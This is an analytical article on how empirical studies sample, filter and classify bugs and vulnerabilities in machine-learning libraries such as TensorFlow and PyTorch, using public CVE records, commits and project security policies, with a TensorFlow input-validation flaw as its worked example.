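# Empirical Studies of Bugs and Vulnerabilities in Machine-Learning Software: Sampling, Root-Cause Taxonomies and Their Limits

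## What these studies do and the records they use

A machine-learning program takes its behaviour from data as well as from rules that a developer wrote. Few developers write the numerical code themselves. Most call a ready-made library such as PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, which does the arithmetic on tensors, the many-dimensional arrays that hold a model's inputs and parameters. Both the libraries and the programs that call them contain bugs.

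For more than a decade, software-engineering researchers have collected public records of these mistakes, read them one at a time, labelled each by cause and effect, and published the share in each category. In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues sorted 683 code changes from seven libraries this way and found that memory handling accounted for 33% of the vulnerabilities and numerical errors for 28.9%. Researchers use these shares to give advice, for instance on what to test first. How well the shares support that advice depends on which records the researchers used and what they did with them.

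### Library bugs and program bugs

A bug, or fault, is a mistake in software that makes it behave wrongly. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, define it as a disparity between the requirements and the functionality that the developers built. A neural network can misbehave even when the code that builds it is correct, because someone set a training parameter badly or trained it on unrepresentative data. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) count such cases as faults too in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*.

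A library bug lies inside TensorFlow, PyTorch or a similar library (many papers say "framework"), while a program bug lies in software that uses the library. A program bug belongs to one project, but a library bug can affect every program that calls the faulty operation, and usually only the library's maintainers can fix it at the source. Humbatova and colleagues studied the mistakes of people who build on a library, so they discarded records about bugs in the library itself. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues searched only the libraries' own code. The two papers' percentages therefore describe different populations of bugs, even where both name the same library.

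The first studies examined bugs in the libraries themselves. In 2012 Thung and colleagues sorted 500 bug reports from three Java projects, Apache Mahout, Lucene and OpenNLP, into existing categories, and in 2017 Sun and colleagues read 329 closed reports from scikit-learn, Caffe and Paddle. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues studied bugs in programs that use TensorFlow. They collected 175 cases from the code-hosting site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and sorted them into seven root causes and four symptoms. Islam and colleagues extended this work to five libraries in 2019, reusing Zhang's list of root causes. These figures come from Humbatova and colleagues' account of the earlier work. For their own study, Humbatova and colleagues built new categories from 1,059 documents and from interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, which yielded 226 of their 375 faults.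 Studies of vulnerabilities followed from 2022, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers applied the method to software built on large language models, including agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and takes actions.

### From a bug to a public record

One flaw in TensorFlow can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The operation QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 rounds each value in a tensor to a fixed-point number and converts it back, which simulates the precision a model loses when it runs on coarser numbers. Its `axis` argument selects the dimension along which each slice gets its own scale, and −1 means that the whole tensor shares one scale. For a tensor with *d* dimensions, the legal values are therefore −1 and the whole numbers from 0 to *d* − 1.

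The developers' check let a call through if `axis` equalled −1 or was smaller than *d*, so it also accepted every number below −1. OSV's *GHSA-mq5c-prh3-3f3h* (2021), a copy of the public notice in an open database of vulnerabilities, includes a call that triggers the flaw with a one-dimensional tensor and `axis` set to −2. Since −2 is smaller than 1, the call passes the check, and the operation uses −2 as a dimension number. This causes a heap underflow, in which the program reads or writes memory that lies before the start of its buffer and may hold other data.

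That makes the mistake a bug. Calling it a vulnerability also claims that an attacker can use it to cause harm. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability (secrets leak, data change, a service stops). The rules also say that behaviour without a security impact should not count, and that others should normally accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability. Studies of machine-learning libraries differ in how strictly they apply any such test.

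A weakness is a general kind of flaw, and a vulnerability is a specific instance of one. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a community-maintained, numbered list of weaknesses. CWE-787, for example, is an out-of-bounds write. One vulnerability can involve several weaknesses. If a buffer overflow occurs only after an integer overflow, the CVE Program's rules treat the pair as one vulnerability, so a researcher who assigns one type to each record has to choose between them.

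Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, in which each identifier refers to one vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers and write the records, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. Many of these organisations make the affected products. GitHub supplied the record for the TensorFlow flaw, and NVD's *CVE-2021-29610 Detail* dates the record to 14 May 2021.

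The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Every NVD entry has a CVE identifier (NVD, *Vulnerabilities*, 2022), so using NVD does not extend a sample beyond the CVE catalogue. NIST adds analysis to the records, such as severity scores, lists of affected products and weakness numbers, and researchers often rely on these additions. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that its analysts now give prompt attention only to records that meet certain priority criteria. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority has provided one, and has moved its backlog of unanalysed records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". A study that takes its labels from NVD will therefore find more gaps in recent years than in older ones.

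A GitHub advisory is a structured notice in the GitHub Advisory Database, with its own identifier. The advisory for this flaw contains the triggering call, the faulty line, the affected version ranges of three TensorFlow packages, the names of the two people at Baidu who reported the flaw, and a link to the fix. Its severity score is 3.6 out of 10 (low), while the score in OSV's *CVE-2021-29610* (2021), a copy of the CVE record, is 7.8 (high) under the same scoring system. The scores differ because whoever set the lower one judged the attack harder to carry out and rated the loss of confidentiality at zero, although the advisory describes attackers reading other data on the heap.

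A fixing commit is the code change that repairs a bug, recorded with a message from the developer and often a link to a discussion. In this case, the repaired TensorFlow source file has a new check before the old one, and the new check rejects any `axis` below −1 with an error message. Commits are useful to these studies because they exist even for bugs that never received a CVE identifier or an advisory, as is the case for most program bugs and many library bugs.

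### The steps of a typical study

In most of the studies, the researchers choose projects, search them for candidate records, filter the candidates by hand, label what remains, count the labels and base their advice on the counts.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues chose popular, mature, open-source libraries with enough vulnerability fixes on record. Theano, Keras and Caffe had too few, so the study can't show whether those three were safer or had documented their fixes less well. Choosing projects is a much larger job when studying bugs in programs that use these libraries, because there are far more candidates. Morovati and colleagues began with 447,948 GitHub repositories that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch. Filters for popularity, recent activity, history and more than one collaborator left 4,057. After a keyword filter and a manual check of the 300 most active, they had 40 systems that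 actually used machine learning.

The search is usually automatic and crude. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues matched security-related keywords against the commits in each library's default branch as it stood on 1 September 2021, which produced 5,609 candidates. They then checked the candidates by hand, looking for a CVE number, reading the title and message, examining the code change and following links to discussions. They kept 683, about one in eight. Their table lists 36 CVEs for TensorFlow and none for the other six libraries, so in the great majority of cases the researchers themselves decided that a change fixed a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug.

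Humbatova and colleagues also found many irrelevant records. Of 100 random candidates they inspected from their selected projects, 97 had nothing to do with the use of a deep-learning framework, and most of those were generic programming bugs. They then listed 105 words related to deep learning, such as "layer", "train" and "tensor", and dropped every GitHub candidate that contained none of them. Even then, only 149 of the 1,059 documents they read from GitHub and Stack Overflow described a fault specific to deep learning.

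Labelling takes most of the work in these studies. In the library study, the first two authors read each of the 683 commits and labelled its vulnerability type, root cause, symptom and fix pattern. They added a category when none fitted and settled disagreements by discussion. They could classify all but 6 cases by symptom, but 62 ended in "Others" for type, 64 for root cause and 97 for fix pattern. Other teams start from existing lists of categories or from free-text labels.

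The largest group of root causes in the study, labeled Data Type, holds 215 cases, or 31.4% of the total. That total includes only vulnerabilities that developers of seven libraries repaired and described in words the search could match, and that two readers then accepted. It excludes flaws that no one had found by September 2021 and repairs with uninformative commit messages.

Because missing checks on tensors were so frequent, the authors end by recommending fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. They also suggest adding the rules of machine-learning libraries to static checkers, which examine code without running it. Both suggestions are sensible, but the counts alone do not test them, since a given tool may be bad at finding even a common kind of bug.

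### One record, four labels

Each of the four labels describes a different aspect of a flaw, as the table below shows for the QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues use this flaw to illustrate one root cause, a lack of validation of tensor and array properties, and give it no other label. The other rows come from applying their categories to the public records.

| Label | Question | Answer for this flaw | Category in the study | Category's share of the 683 |
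|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness type | What kind of flaw is it? | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | Buffer | 14% |
| Root cause | What mistake let it in? | A check that accepts values of `axis` below −1 | Data Type | 31.4% |
| Symptom | What happens when someone triggers it? | Memory access before the start of the buffer, possibly a crash | Segmentation Fault | 26% |
| Fix pattern | How did the developers repair it? | A new check that `axis` is at least −1 | Add Checkers | 22.6% |

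None of the four answers can be inferred from another. An out-of-bounds write can come from an integer overflow rather than a missing check, and a missing check can produce a wrong result without a memory error. The weakness type and symptom are more useful to readers who want to know what attackers gain, while the root cause and fix pattern are more useful to developers deciding what to look for in code review. A statement such as "most of these vulnerabilities are about memory" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four columns it came from.

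Each answer is also less certain than it looks in a table. NVD lists two weakness types for the flaw. NIST chose CWE-787, and GitHub chose CWE-665, improper initialization, which fits poorly with a description that mentions no uninitialized value. The symptom is inferred, because the advisory describes what an attacker could read or write but reports no crash, and an access may go unnoticed if it lands on memory the program owns. The developers had written a check but got its logic wrong, so a reader could reasonably classify the root cause as faulty logic, a separate category in the study, instead of missing validation.

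NVD's *CVE-2020-15265 Detail* covers an earlier vulnerability in the same argument. At that time, TensorFlow guarded against an invalid `axis` only with a debugging check that normal builds leave out. A bad value therefore led to an out-of-bounds access and a segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a program for touching memory it may not use. The developers patched this, and the faulty "or" condition of the 2021 record is in the version of the file that the patch produced. The second vulnerability therefore very probably resulted from an incomplete repair of the first. A study that counts CVE records would count both, and both would strengthen the finding that missing checks are common.

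## Finding candidate records: databases, code changes and forums

Someone reported the 2020 TensorFlow `axis` flaw in a GitHub issue, and researchers at Baidu reported the 2021 one. A researcher studying bugs could find both in several places, because each has an entry in TensorFlow's index of security advisories, a CVE record and a fixing commit. Most bugs leave fewer records. If a maintainer notices a mistake and fixes it quickly, the only record may be a commit with a short message. Where researchers search therefore limits which bugs they can count.

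### What each source contains

| Source | What it contains | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CVE record or NVD entry | An identifier, a short description, affected versions, links, often a weakness type and a severity score | Ordinary bugs, and flaws for which nobody requested an identifier |
| GitHub advisory | Much the same, plus the impact, the patch and often code that triggers the flaw | Flaws in projects whose maintainers do not write advisories |
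| Fixing commit | The exact code change and the developer's message | An account of the symptom, and often of the cause |
| Pull request (a proposed change that others review before it enters the code) | One or more commits, a description and the reviewers' comments | Repairs that maintainers commit directly |
| Issue | A user's account of what went wrong, often with code to reproduce it | The cause, unless someone has diagnosed it; many issues are questions or feature requests |
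| Stack Overflow post | A question, a piece of code and perhaps an accepted answer | The surrounding project, and every mistake that people solved without asking |

CVE records are the easiest to collect, because each has an identifier and a fixed format. GCVE, an open vulnerability database, has a record from 12 August 2021 for an out-of-bounds read in TensorFlow. The record gives the weakness number and links to the advisory and the fixing commit, so a script can get from the record to the repaired code.

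NVD is incomplete even for public flaws. *A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software* (2019) covers 624 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 205 Java projects that the software company SAP uses. Of these, 29 had no CVE identifier and 46 had one but did not yet appear in NVD, so a search of NVD would have missed 75, or 12%. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2021), in *SPI*, say that the vast majority of vulnerabilities and their patches never reach public databases. This is harder to check because nobody keeps a list of unannounced fixes.

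The catalogue's contents also depend on who has looked for vulnerabilities. For 2021, up to the release of version 2.6.0, TensorFlow lists 166 advisories, and 154 of them credit researchers at two Chinese companies, Baidu and Qihoo 360. A library that no such team has examined may have few records even if its code has many flaws. When NIST adds information to NVD records, it now favours flaws in software that the US federal government uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a record outside its priorities.

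Advisories contain more detail, but few machine-learning projects publish them. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined TensorFlow, PyTorch, OpenCV, Keras and Caffe, and found that only TensorFlow maintained security advisories in its official project. For the other four, the researchers had to rely on code changes and the discussions around them.

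Stack Overflow has been more useful for studying program bugs than library vulnerabilities. People post there when their own code fails, so Zhang et al., Islam et al. and Humbatova et al. all used it. Library maintainers fix their code on GitHub, and neither Shiri Harzevili et al. nor Lai et al. searched Stack Overflow for vulnerabilities.

### Searching commits in seven libraries

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues took their keywords from a 2017 paper by Zhou and Sharma on finding security problems in commit messages and bug reports. The keywords are regular expressions, text patterns that allow for variant spellings and endings. The researchers searched commit titles and messages for these patterns and found 5,609 matching commits.

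In the manual checks that followed, the researchers accepted any commit with a CVE number because security professionals had already confirmed the flaw. For the rest, they needed other signs of a flaw. For example, an added null-pointer check led them to look for a null-pointer flaw.

After the checks, 250 of 1,197 candidates remained in TensorFlow (21%), 75 of 563 in PyTorch (13%), 149 of 1,198 in NumPy (12%) and 42 of 793 in SciPy (5%). For each useful record, the same patterns returned nearly five times as many irrelevant candidates in SciPy as in TensorFlow. Keyword matches alone would have been a poor guide to which library had more vulnerabilities, since NumPy and TensorFlow had almost the same number of matches.

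A 2022 preprint of the study covers five of the seven libraries and describes two steps that the final paper leaves out. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues first extracted each library's CVEs from NVD and looked for commits whose messages contained their identifiers. They also grouped commits that fixed the same flaw, so that each vulnerability would count once.

### Searching pull requests in five frameworks

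Lai and colleagues ran two searches. One collected official vulnerabilities by querying NVD for each framework's name and returned 443 CVEs: 407 for TensorFlow, 35 for OpenCV, 1 for PyTorch and none for Keras or Caffe. The other covered material created on or before 10 January 2023 and looked for what they call latent vulnerabilities, meaning repairs that the projects had made without necessarily reporting a flaw to NVD.

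They developed the keywords for this second search in four steps:

1. They combined the keywords from an earlier study of vulnerable code changes with Zhou and Sharma's regular expressions.
2. They tested the combined set on TensorFlow's official advisories.
3. They read the advisories that the keywords had missed, and changed the keywords to catch them.
4. They searched all five projects, read the results, and adjusted the keywords again to remove false matches.

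The researchers then applied the final patterns to the title and description of each pull request. They kept only merged requests, because these come with a patch and a discussion that help a reader identify the cause. This left 3,164 pull requests containing 6,753 commits. Two authors then independently labelled each record, including whether it was a vulnerability.

The final dataset has 3,049 records. The paper's introduction gives the starting material as over 10,360 commits and pull requests plus 443 CVEs, but the larger figure already includes the CVEs. The paper's table lists 3,164 pull requests, 6,753 commits and 443 CVEs, which add up to exactly 10,360. The commits came from the matched pull requests, so there were closer to 3,600 separate candidates than 10,000.

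### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a keyword filter works. Precision is the share of matched records that the researchers wanted, and recall is the share of all wanted records that the filter matched:

precision = wanted records matched ÷ all records matched

recall = wanted records matched ÷ all wanted records

Adding patterns to the filter usually raises recall and lowers precision. Researchers can make up for low precision by reading every match and discarding the irrelevant ones, though this takes time. They can't fix low recall this way, because they don't read the records that the filter did not match.

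The search by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues had a precision of 12% (683 of 5,609 candidates), if their own decisions count as correct. Its recall is unknown.

Lai and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 82.39% on GitHub and a "precision" of 99.03% on TensorFlow's advisories. Both labels are misleading. If they kept all 443 CVEs, their other 2,606 records came from the 3,164 pull requests. That is 82.4% of the pull requests, so the "accuracy" is almost certainly the precision of the pull-request search.

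The 99.03% measures recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that the filter found. It isn't a useful measure of precision. Every advisory describes a vulnerability, so the test set contained nothing that the filter could match by mistake. Even as an estimate of recall it is optimistic, because the researchers tested the keywords on the same advisories they had used to improve them. Advisories are also easier to match than pull requests. They describe security flaws in standard terms, whereas a developer who opens a pull request may mention only that a function now handles empty input.

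To measure recall on pull requests, someone would have to read a random sample of those that the filter rejected. The filter kept only 286 of PyTorch's 62,215 pull requests, so even a small error rate among the rejected ones matters. If one in 200 of them repaired a vulnerability, the filter would have missed about 310, more than the roughly 216 that the researchers accepted.

For comparison, *Using Machine Learning to Identify Security Issues in Open-Source Libraries* (Sharma, 2018) describes a classifier trained for this task. Over more than three months of commercial use, it had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.74, so it missed about a quarter of what it was meant to find. It also found 349 hidden vulnerabilities. Both studies of machine-learning libraries used Zhou and Sharma's text patterns rather than a trained model.

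### How the patterns widen the catch

Lai and colleagues' final list has eleven groups of patterns. Some patterns are specific, such as "use after free" or "remote code execution", while others are everyday words in software development. "Crash" matches any fix for a program that stopped unexpectedly, whatever the cause. One of the paper's examples is a Keras change whose title includes "fix crash if y is none", where `y` holds the training labels. "Fatal" matches any mention of a fatal error, including one in a test or a build script.

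Searching for "validate" and "validation" helps to find missing input checks, a common cause of vulnerabilities in these libraries. In machine learning, though, "validation" is also the standard term for checking a model on data held back from training. A pull request that changes how a library prints the validation loss would match, although it has nothing to do with security. Similarly, the pattern "overflow" matches any description with a link to stackoverflow.com.

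The patterns can also match records whose titles don't suggest a flaw. Lai and colleagues discuss a PyTorch change titled "Dataparallel: Gpu imbalance warning". None of their patterns matches that title, so the match must have come from the description. The change concerns training on several graphics processors of unequal capacity, where PyTorch could run out of memory and crash. After the filter let the change through, the readers still had to decide whether it concerned a vulnerability.

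### Tuning on TensorFlow's wording

A keyword list that works on TensorFlow's advisories partly reflects how TensorFlow's security team writes. Sixteen of the titles from 2021 in TensorFlow's index describe a failed `CHECK`, an assertion in its C++ code that stops the program when a condition is false. Twelve more begin with "Reference binding to null" or "nullptr". The final patterns of Lai and colleagues include "check.fail" and "reference.binding.to.null", where each dot matches any character. These fit TensorFlow's titles exactly, but developers elsewhere may describe the same mistake differently. Messages such as "reject negative axis" or "add missing nullptr guard" would match none of the patterns.

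The results are consistent with this concern. If Lai and colleagues kept every CVE, they accepted about 90% of the matched pull requests in TensorFlow, 76% in PyTorch, 73% in Caffe, 72% in OpenCV and 46% in Keras. The patterns were most precise in TensorFlow, the project on which the researchers had tuned them. But precision also depends on how many vulnerabilities a project contains, so tuning may not have caused the differences. These percentages also do not directly measure recall.

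The share of pull requests that matched differs far more, at 8.7% in TensorFlow (1,950 of 22,484) and 0.5% in PyTorch (286 of 62,215). TensorFlow may have repaired more flaws, given the attention it received from Baidu and Qihoo 360, or its developers may have used the words on the list more often. The rule that a pull request must be merged could also explain the difference. Some projects copy an approved change into the code by another route and then close the request, so a search restricted to merged requests would miss those repairs.

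### TensorFlow's 36 CVEs

The later dataset contains far more TensorFlow records than the earlier one, and CVEs account for part of the difference. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues list 36 for TensorFlow as of 1 September 2021. Lai and colleagues write that the number of TensorFlow vulnerabilities rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021, and to 407 by January 2023.

The 243 is the total for all years through 2021, not a yearly count. The stack.watch page *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*, which groups CVE records by product, lists 7 for 2019, 35 for 2020, 201 for 2021 and 164 for 2022, and the first three add up to 243. Lai and colleagues therefore compared the figure for 2020 alone with a cumulative total. The yearly count rose from about 35 to about 201, still a nearly sixfold increase.

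The count of 36 is too low on either reading. By the release of version 2.6.0, TensorFlow had listed 34 advisories for 2020 and 166 for 2021. Vulners, a vulnerability search engine, lists CVE records from the two large batches of 2021 dated 14 May and 12 August, both before the September cut-off. About 200 TensorFlow CVEs were therefore public when Shiri Harzevili and colleagues collected their data, and 36 is close to the number for 2020 alone.

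Judging by the method in the 2022 preprint, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues may have counted only the CVEs whose identifiers they found in commit messages. The 36 would then be the CVEs they could link to a repair, and the rest would be missing because developers had not mentioned them. An outdated list of CVEs would also have lowered the count. The published description is not detailed enough to tell which happened.

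Either way, some of the 250 TensorFlow records are probably fixes for flaws that have a CVE outside the 36. The QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw, which the researchers use as an example, received its identifier in May 2021. Official confirmation was therefore probably less rare in the sample than it seemed. The other 433 records come from libraries for which the study lists no CVEs, so the researchers still relied on their own judgement for at least 63% of the sample.

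### Why the two totals differ

The table lists the counts for the two libraries that both studies cover. The last row is based on the assumption that Lai and colleagues kept every CVE.

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| **Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, to September 2021** | | |
| Commits that matched | 1,197 | 563 |
| Records kept | 250 | 75 |
| **Lai and colleagues, to January 2023** | | |
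| CVEs | 407 | 1 |
| Merged pull requests that matched | 1,950 | 286 |
| Records kept | 2,154 | 217 |
| Pull requests among those kept | 1,747 | 216 |

The later cut-off explains only part of the TensorFlow increase. Around 200 of the 407 CVEs appeared after 1 September 2021, too late for Shiri Harzevili and colleagues to include, and these make up about a tenth of the 1,904 additional records. Some of the pull requests must also date from the sixteen months after that date. But if all the additional records did, TensorFlow's developers would have fixed nearly 120 vulnerabilities a month in that period, compared with fewer than four a month in the almost six years between Google's release of the code and September 2021.

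The unit of counting can raise or lower a total. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues started from commits, and the web page for their data describes the 683 records as "vulnerable related commits", although the paper calls them unique vulnerabilities. The two counts can differ greatly. The 624 Java vulnerabilities in *A Manually-Curated Dataset of Fixes to Vulnerabilities of Open-Source Software* correspond to 1,282 fixing commits, about two each. Lai and colleagues counted pull requests, and the 1,950 that matched in TensorFlow contain 3,072 commits. Counting pull requests should therefore give a lower total than counting commits, so it cannot explain the increase.

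Adding the CVEs as separate records raises the total. TensorFlow's May 2021 batch contains fifteen advisories for a division by zero in different parts of TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and small devices. A developer could fix several of these in one pull request, but each CVE counts separately. A flaw would also count twice if the dataset included both its CVE and the pull request that fixed it, and Lai and colleagues don't describe a step for merging such pairs. Still, the CVEs account for at most 371 (407 minus 36) of the 1,904 additional records. The rest, about four-fifths, are pull requests.

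The remaining possible explanations are the search and the reading that followed it. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues found only 1,197 candidate commits in TensorFlow, so even if they had accepted every one, their total would have been little more than half of 2,154. The wider search patterns must have contributed, and the text each team searched may have too, since a pull-request description is often longer than a commit message.

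For PyTorch, by contrast, the number of candidates fell from 563 commits in the earlier search to 286 pull requests in the later one, yet the number of accepted records almost tripled. The later team accepted about three candidates in four, and the earlier team about one in eight. Better-targeted search patterns could explain some of that gap and a broader definition of a vulnerability the rest, but the published totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

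These choices affect comparisons between libraries as well as the totals. TensorFlow has 3.3 times as many vulnerabilities as PyTorch in the data of Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, and 9.9 times as many in the data of Lai and colleagues. Leaving out the CVEs lowers the second ratio only to 8.1. Neither ratio is a sound estimate of how much safer PyTorch is, because both depend on what the developers wrote down and which words the researchers searched for.

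Both teams have published their data, so someone could test these explanations by removing everything after 1 September 2021 from the later dataset and matching the rest to the earlier commits. For each record that appears in only one list, they could then check whether the other team's patterns missed it or that team's readers rejected it.

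## Deciding which bugs are vulnerabilities

The two teams' acceptance rates for PyTorch differ, perhaps partly because the teams disagreed about which bugs to call vulnerabilities. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker controls an input that causes harm when the faulty code handles it.

### Attacker, input and harm

The CVE Program requires that someone can exploit a weakness to cause harm, and an older wording of its rules, reproduced in Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, had the same requirement. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVE identifiers, has a looser test. Under the definition in its *Vulnerability*, it is enough that someone can use a product in an unintended way and that this violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. A bug that lets users crash only their own program by misusing a function could meet that test.

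Whether the QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw is a vulnerability depends on what the attacker controls. Whoever builds a model sets `axis`, and the value stays fixed while the model processes data, so someone who only sends images to a finished model cannot change it. To set it to −2, an attacker would have to supply the model or find an application that passes a user's number straight to the operation. In a researcher's own script, the same value only causes a failure for the researcher.

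A fixing commit shows the missing check but seldom shows who could have reached the faulty line. Researchers who work from commits therefore tend to infer whether a bug is a vulnerability from the kind of mistake. For example, they count an out-of-bounds write as a vulnerability because such writes are often dangerous.

### What the seven-library study counted

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues counted memory leaks, results with too little numerical precision, and out-of-range dates as vulnerabilities. A program leaks memory when it keeps memory it no longer needs. NumPy's C code must release Python objects explicitly, and in one of the study's examples a developer created an object and never released it. Of the study's 149 NumPy records, 64 are leaks.

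The date problem comes from pandas, a library for tables of data. It traditionally stores a point in time as a 64-bit count of nanoseconds from 1970. This covers about 292 years in each direction, so a date in 2300 does not fit. The study attributes nine pandas vulnerabilities to dates outside this range.

Any of these could matter to security in the right setting. If a web service calls a leaking function for every request, an attacker can send requests until the memory runs out. The researchers also argue that attackers could exploit the limited range of a variable to make a model's results inconsistent. But they did not record who could trigger each flaw or how severe it was, so a leak of a few bytes per call counts as much as a flaw that lets an attacker write to any memory they choose. The 36 CVEs in their table give little outside support for the other labels.

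The choice affects the main result. The table below shows the study's vulnerability types, first as published and then without the 133 memory leaks and the 30 cases of insufficient precision.

| Vulnerability type | All records | Without leaks and low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 226 (33.1%) | 93 (17.9%) |
| Numeric | 198 (29.0%) | 168 (32.3%) |
| Buffer | 96 (14.1%) | 96 (18.5%) |
| Others | 62 (9.1%) | 62 (11.9%) |
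| Resource | 54 (7.9%) | 54 (10.4%) |
| Concurrency | 47 (6.9%) | 47 (9.0%) |
| Total | 683 | 520 |

Memory falls from first place to third, just behind buffer errors. The gap between libraries also widens, with TensorFlow having 1.7 times as many records as NumPy in the full data and 3.2 times as many in the reduced data. Removing every leak is too strict because some were probably exploitable, so a careful reading of each case would give figures between the two columns. Numerical errors and buffer errors are common under either rule.

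The looseness also affects the study's comparison with ordinary software. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues declined to reuse existing bug taxonomies because vulnerabilities can differ greatly from general bugs. They then compared the share of each type in their dataset with the shares in Tan and colleagues' study of Mozilla, Apache and Linux, calling that study's cases "vulnerabilities" in one passage and "bugs" in another. Memory leaks were the most frequent type in both datasets, but this agreement is weak evidence about security if both contain many ordinary bugs.

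### The case for a broad definition, and for a narrow one

One argument for a broad definition of vulnerability is that developers can find and fix a flaw without requesting an identifier. Lai and colleagues add that verification for NVD normally takes weeks or months. By January 2023, PyTorch's developers had fixed many out-of-bounds accesses and null-pointer errors, but the library had only one CVE. A study restricted to official records would therefore have had almost nothing to report about one of the most widely used libraries.

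The best reply is that a fix may have gone unannounced because it had no effect on security. PyTorch's lack of CVEs shows that official records were incomplete or that few people had looked, but it does not show which of its bug fixes were vulnerabilities. Finding out would require sampling those fixes and trying to trigger each flaw from a place an attacker could reach, whereas both teams decided by reading.

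The main argument for a narrow definition is that security teams have limited time and want to know which mistakes let attackers in. If a fifth of the records are memory leaks, many of them in functions that no outsider can call, the share of each bug type mostly describes what developers repair. Requiring evidence of exploitation would also make studies easier to compare, because each research team would have to describe the attack it had in mind.

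It is hard to decide which bugs are vulnerabilities because exploitability depends on where people run the code. A library's developers don't know whether a given function will process a researcher's own files or uploads from strangers. Building a working attack also takes skill and time, so requiring one would leave out flaws that nobody has tried to exploit. A project that decides which attacks count also sets the limits of its own responsibility.

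Broad samples are still useful for studying security-related bugs, such as missing checks that could be dangerous in some settings, but they are poor evidence about what attackers can do. A study can serve both purposes if it records the assumed attacker for each case, because readers can then apply a stricter rule for what counts as a vulnerability.

### What TensorFlow and PyTorch accept as a vulnerability

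Both projects now publish policies that exclude much of what researchers have counted as vulnerabilities. The main reason is that a model can contain instructions as well as numbers. TensorFlow executes a model as a program, and its developers warn that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. Anyone running one should use a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

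Under TensorFlow's policy as of June 2026, an issue counts as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use that the developers describe as safe. For memory corruption, an attacker must be able to exploit the flaw through a harmless model of the kind used in production. The developers ask anyone reporting such a flaw to demonstrate an attack on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. The QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw would probably fail this test, because a harmless model would have a legal value of `axis`.

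Whether a crash on malformed input counts as a vulnerability depends on the type of input. TensorFlow's developers consider it safe to process untrusted files in eight formats, including PNG images, WAV audio and CSV tables, so a crash caused by an uploaded PNG counts under the policy. Video is not one of the eight, and the developers expect users to process untrusted video in a sandbox. A crash that requires an altered model does not count. A denial of service in which one model brings down a server it shares with others does not count either, because models can exhaust a machine in many ways and operators have other defences.

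PyTorch's policy changed more visibly between versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0. The earlier document, *Reporting Security Issues*, is seven lines long. It contains a request to report problems and a link to a disclosure page run by Facebook, but no definition of a vulnerability. The later one, *Security Policy*, has a long section on safe use that covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs, data privacy and distributed computing. PyTorch's developers state that none of these topics count as vulnerabilities.

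This wording leaves it unclear whether crashes on malformed input count as vulnerabilities. Untrusted inputs are on the list, so a literal reading would exclude every flaw that an attacker triggers with bad data. But in the same passage the developers tell users to install the latest security patches as protection against malicious inputs, which suggests that they repair some of these flaws as security problems.

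| Situation | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| A user runs an untrusted model, and it executes harmful code | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
| An operation corrupts memory | Counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a harmless production model | No specific rule |
| A malformed PNG image crashes the program | Within the uses described as safe | Unclear |
| One model exhausts a shared server | Not a vulnerability | No specific rule |
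| An outsider with network access sends work to the distributed-computing service | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

PyTorch's policy has also made one kind of flaw easier to recognise as a vulnerability. PyTorch often stores models with pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads a file. The `weights_only=True` option of `torch.load` is meant to prevent this by restricting what the file can contain, and the policy describes the option as secure to the developers' knowledge. OSV's *PyTorch*, a copy of the advisory for CVE-2025-32434, reports a way to run code despite the option. The reporter cited PyTorch's own statement as the reason this mattered. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) covers another flaw in the same protection, with a severity score of 8.8. Both attacks use an untrusted file, which would normally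 put them outside the policy, but they count because the developers had told users that this way of loading files was safe.

### Who can assign an identifier

A project's policy does not determine what enters the CVE catalogue. Each CVE Numbering Authority has a scope, the products or types of report it is responsible for. According to the CVE Program, authorities of last resort handle vulnerabilities outside every other scope. Other authorities, such as VulDB, collect reports about products they do not make.

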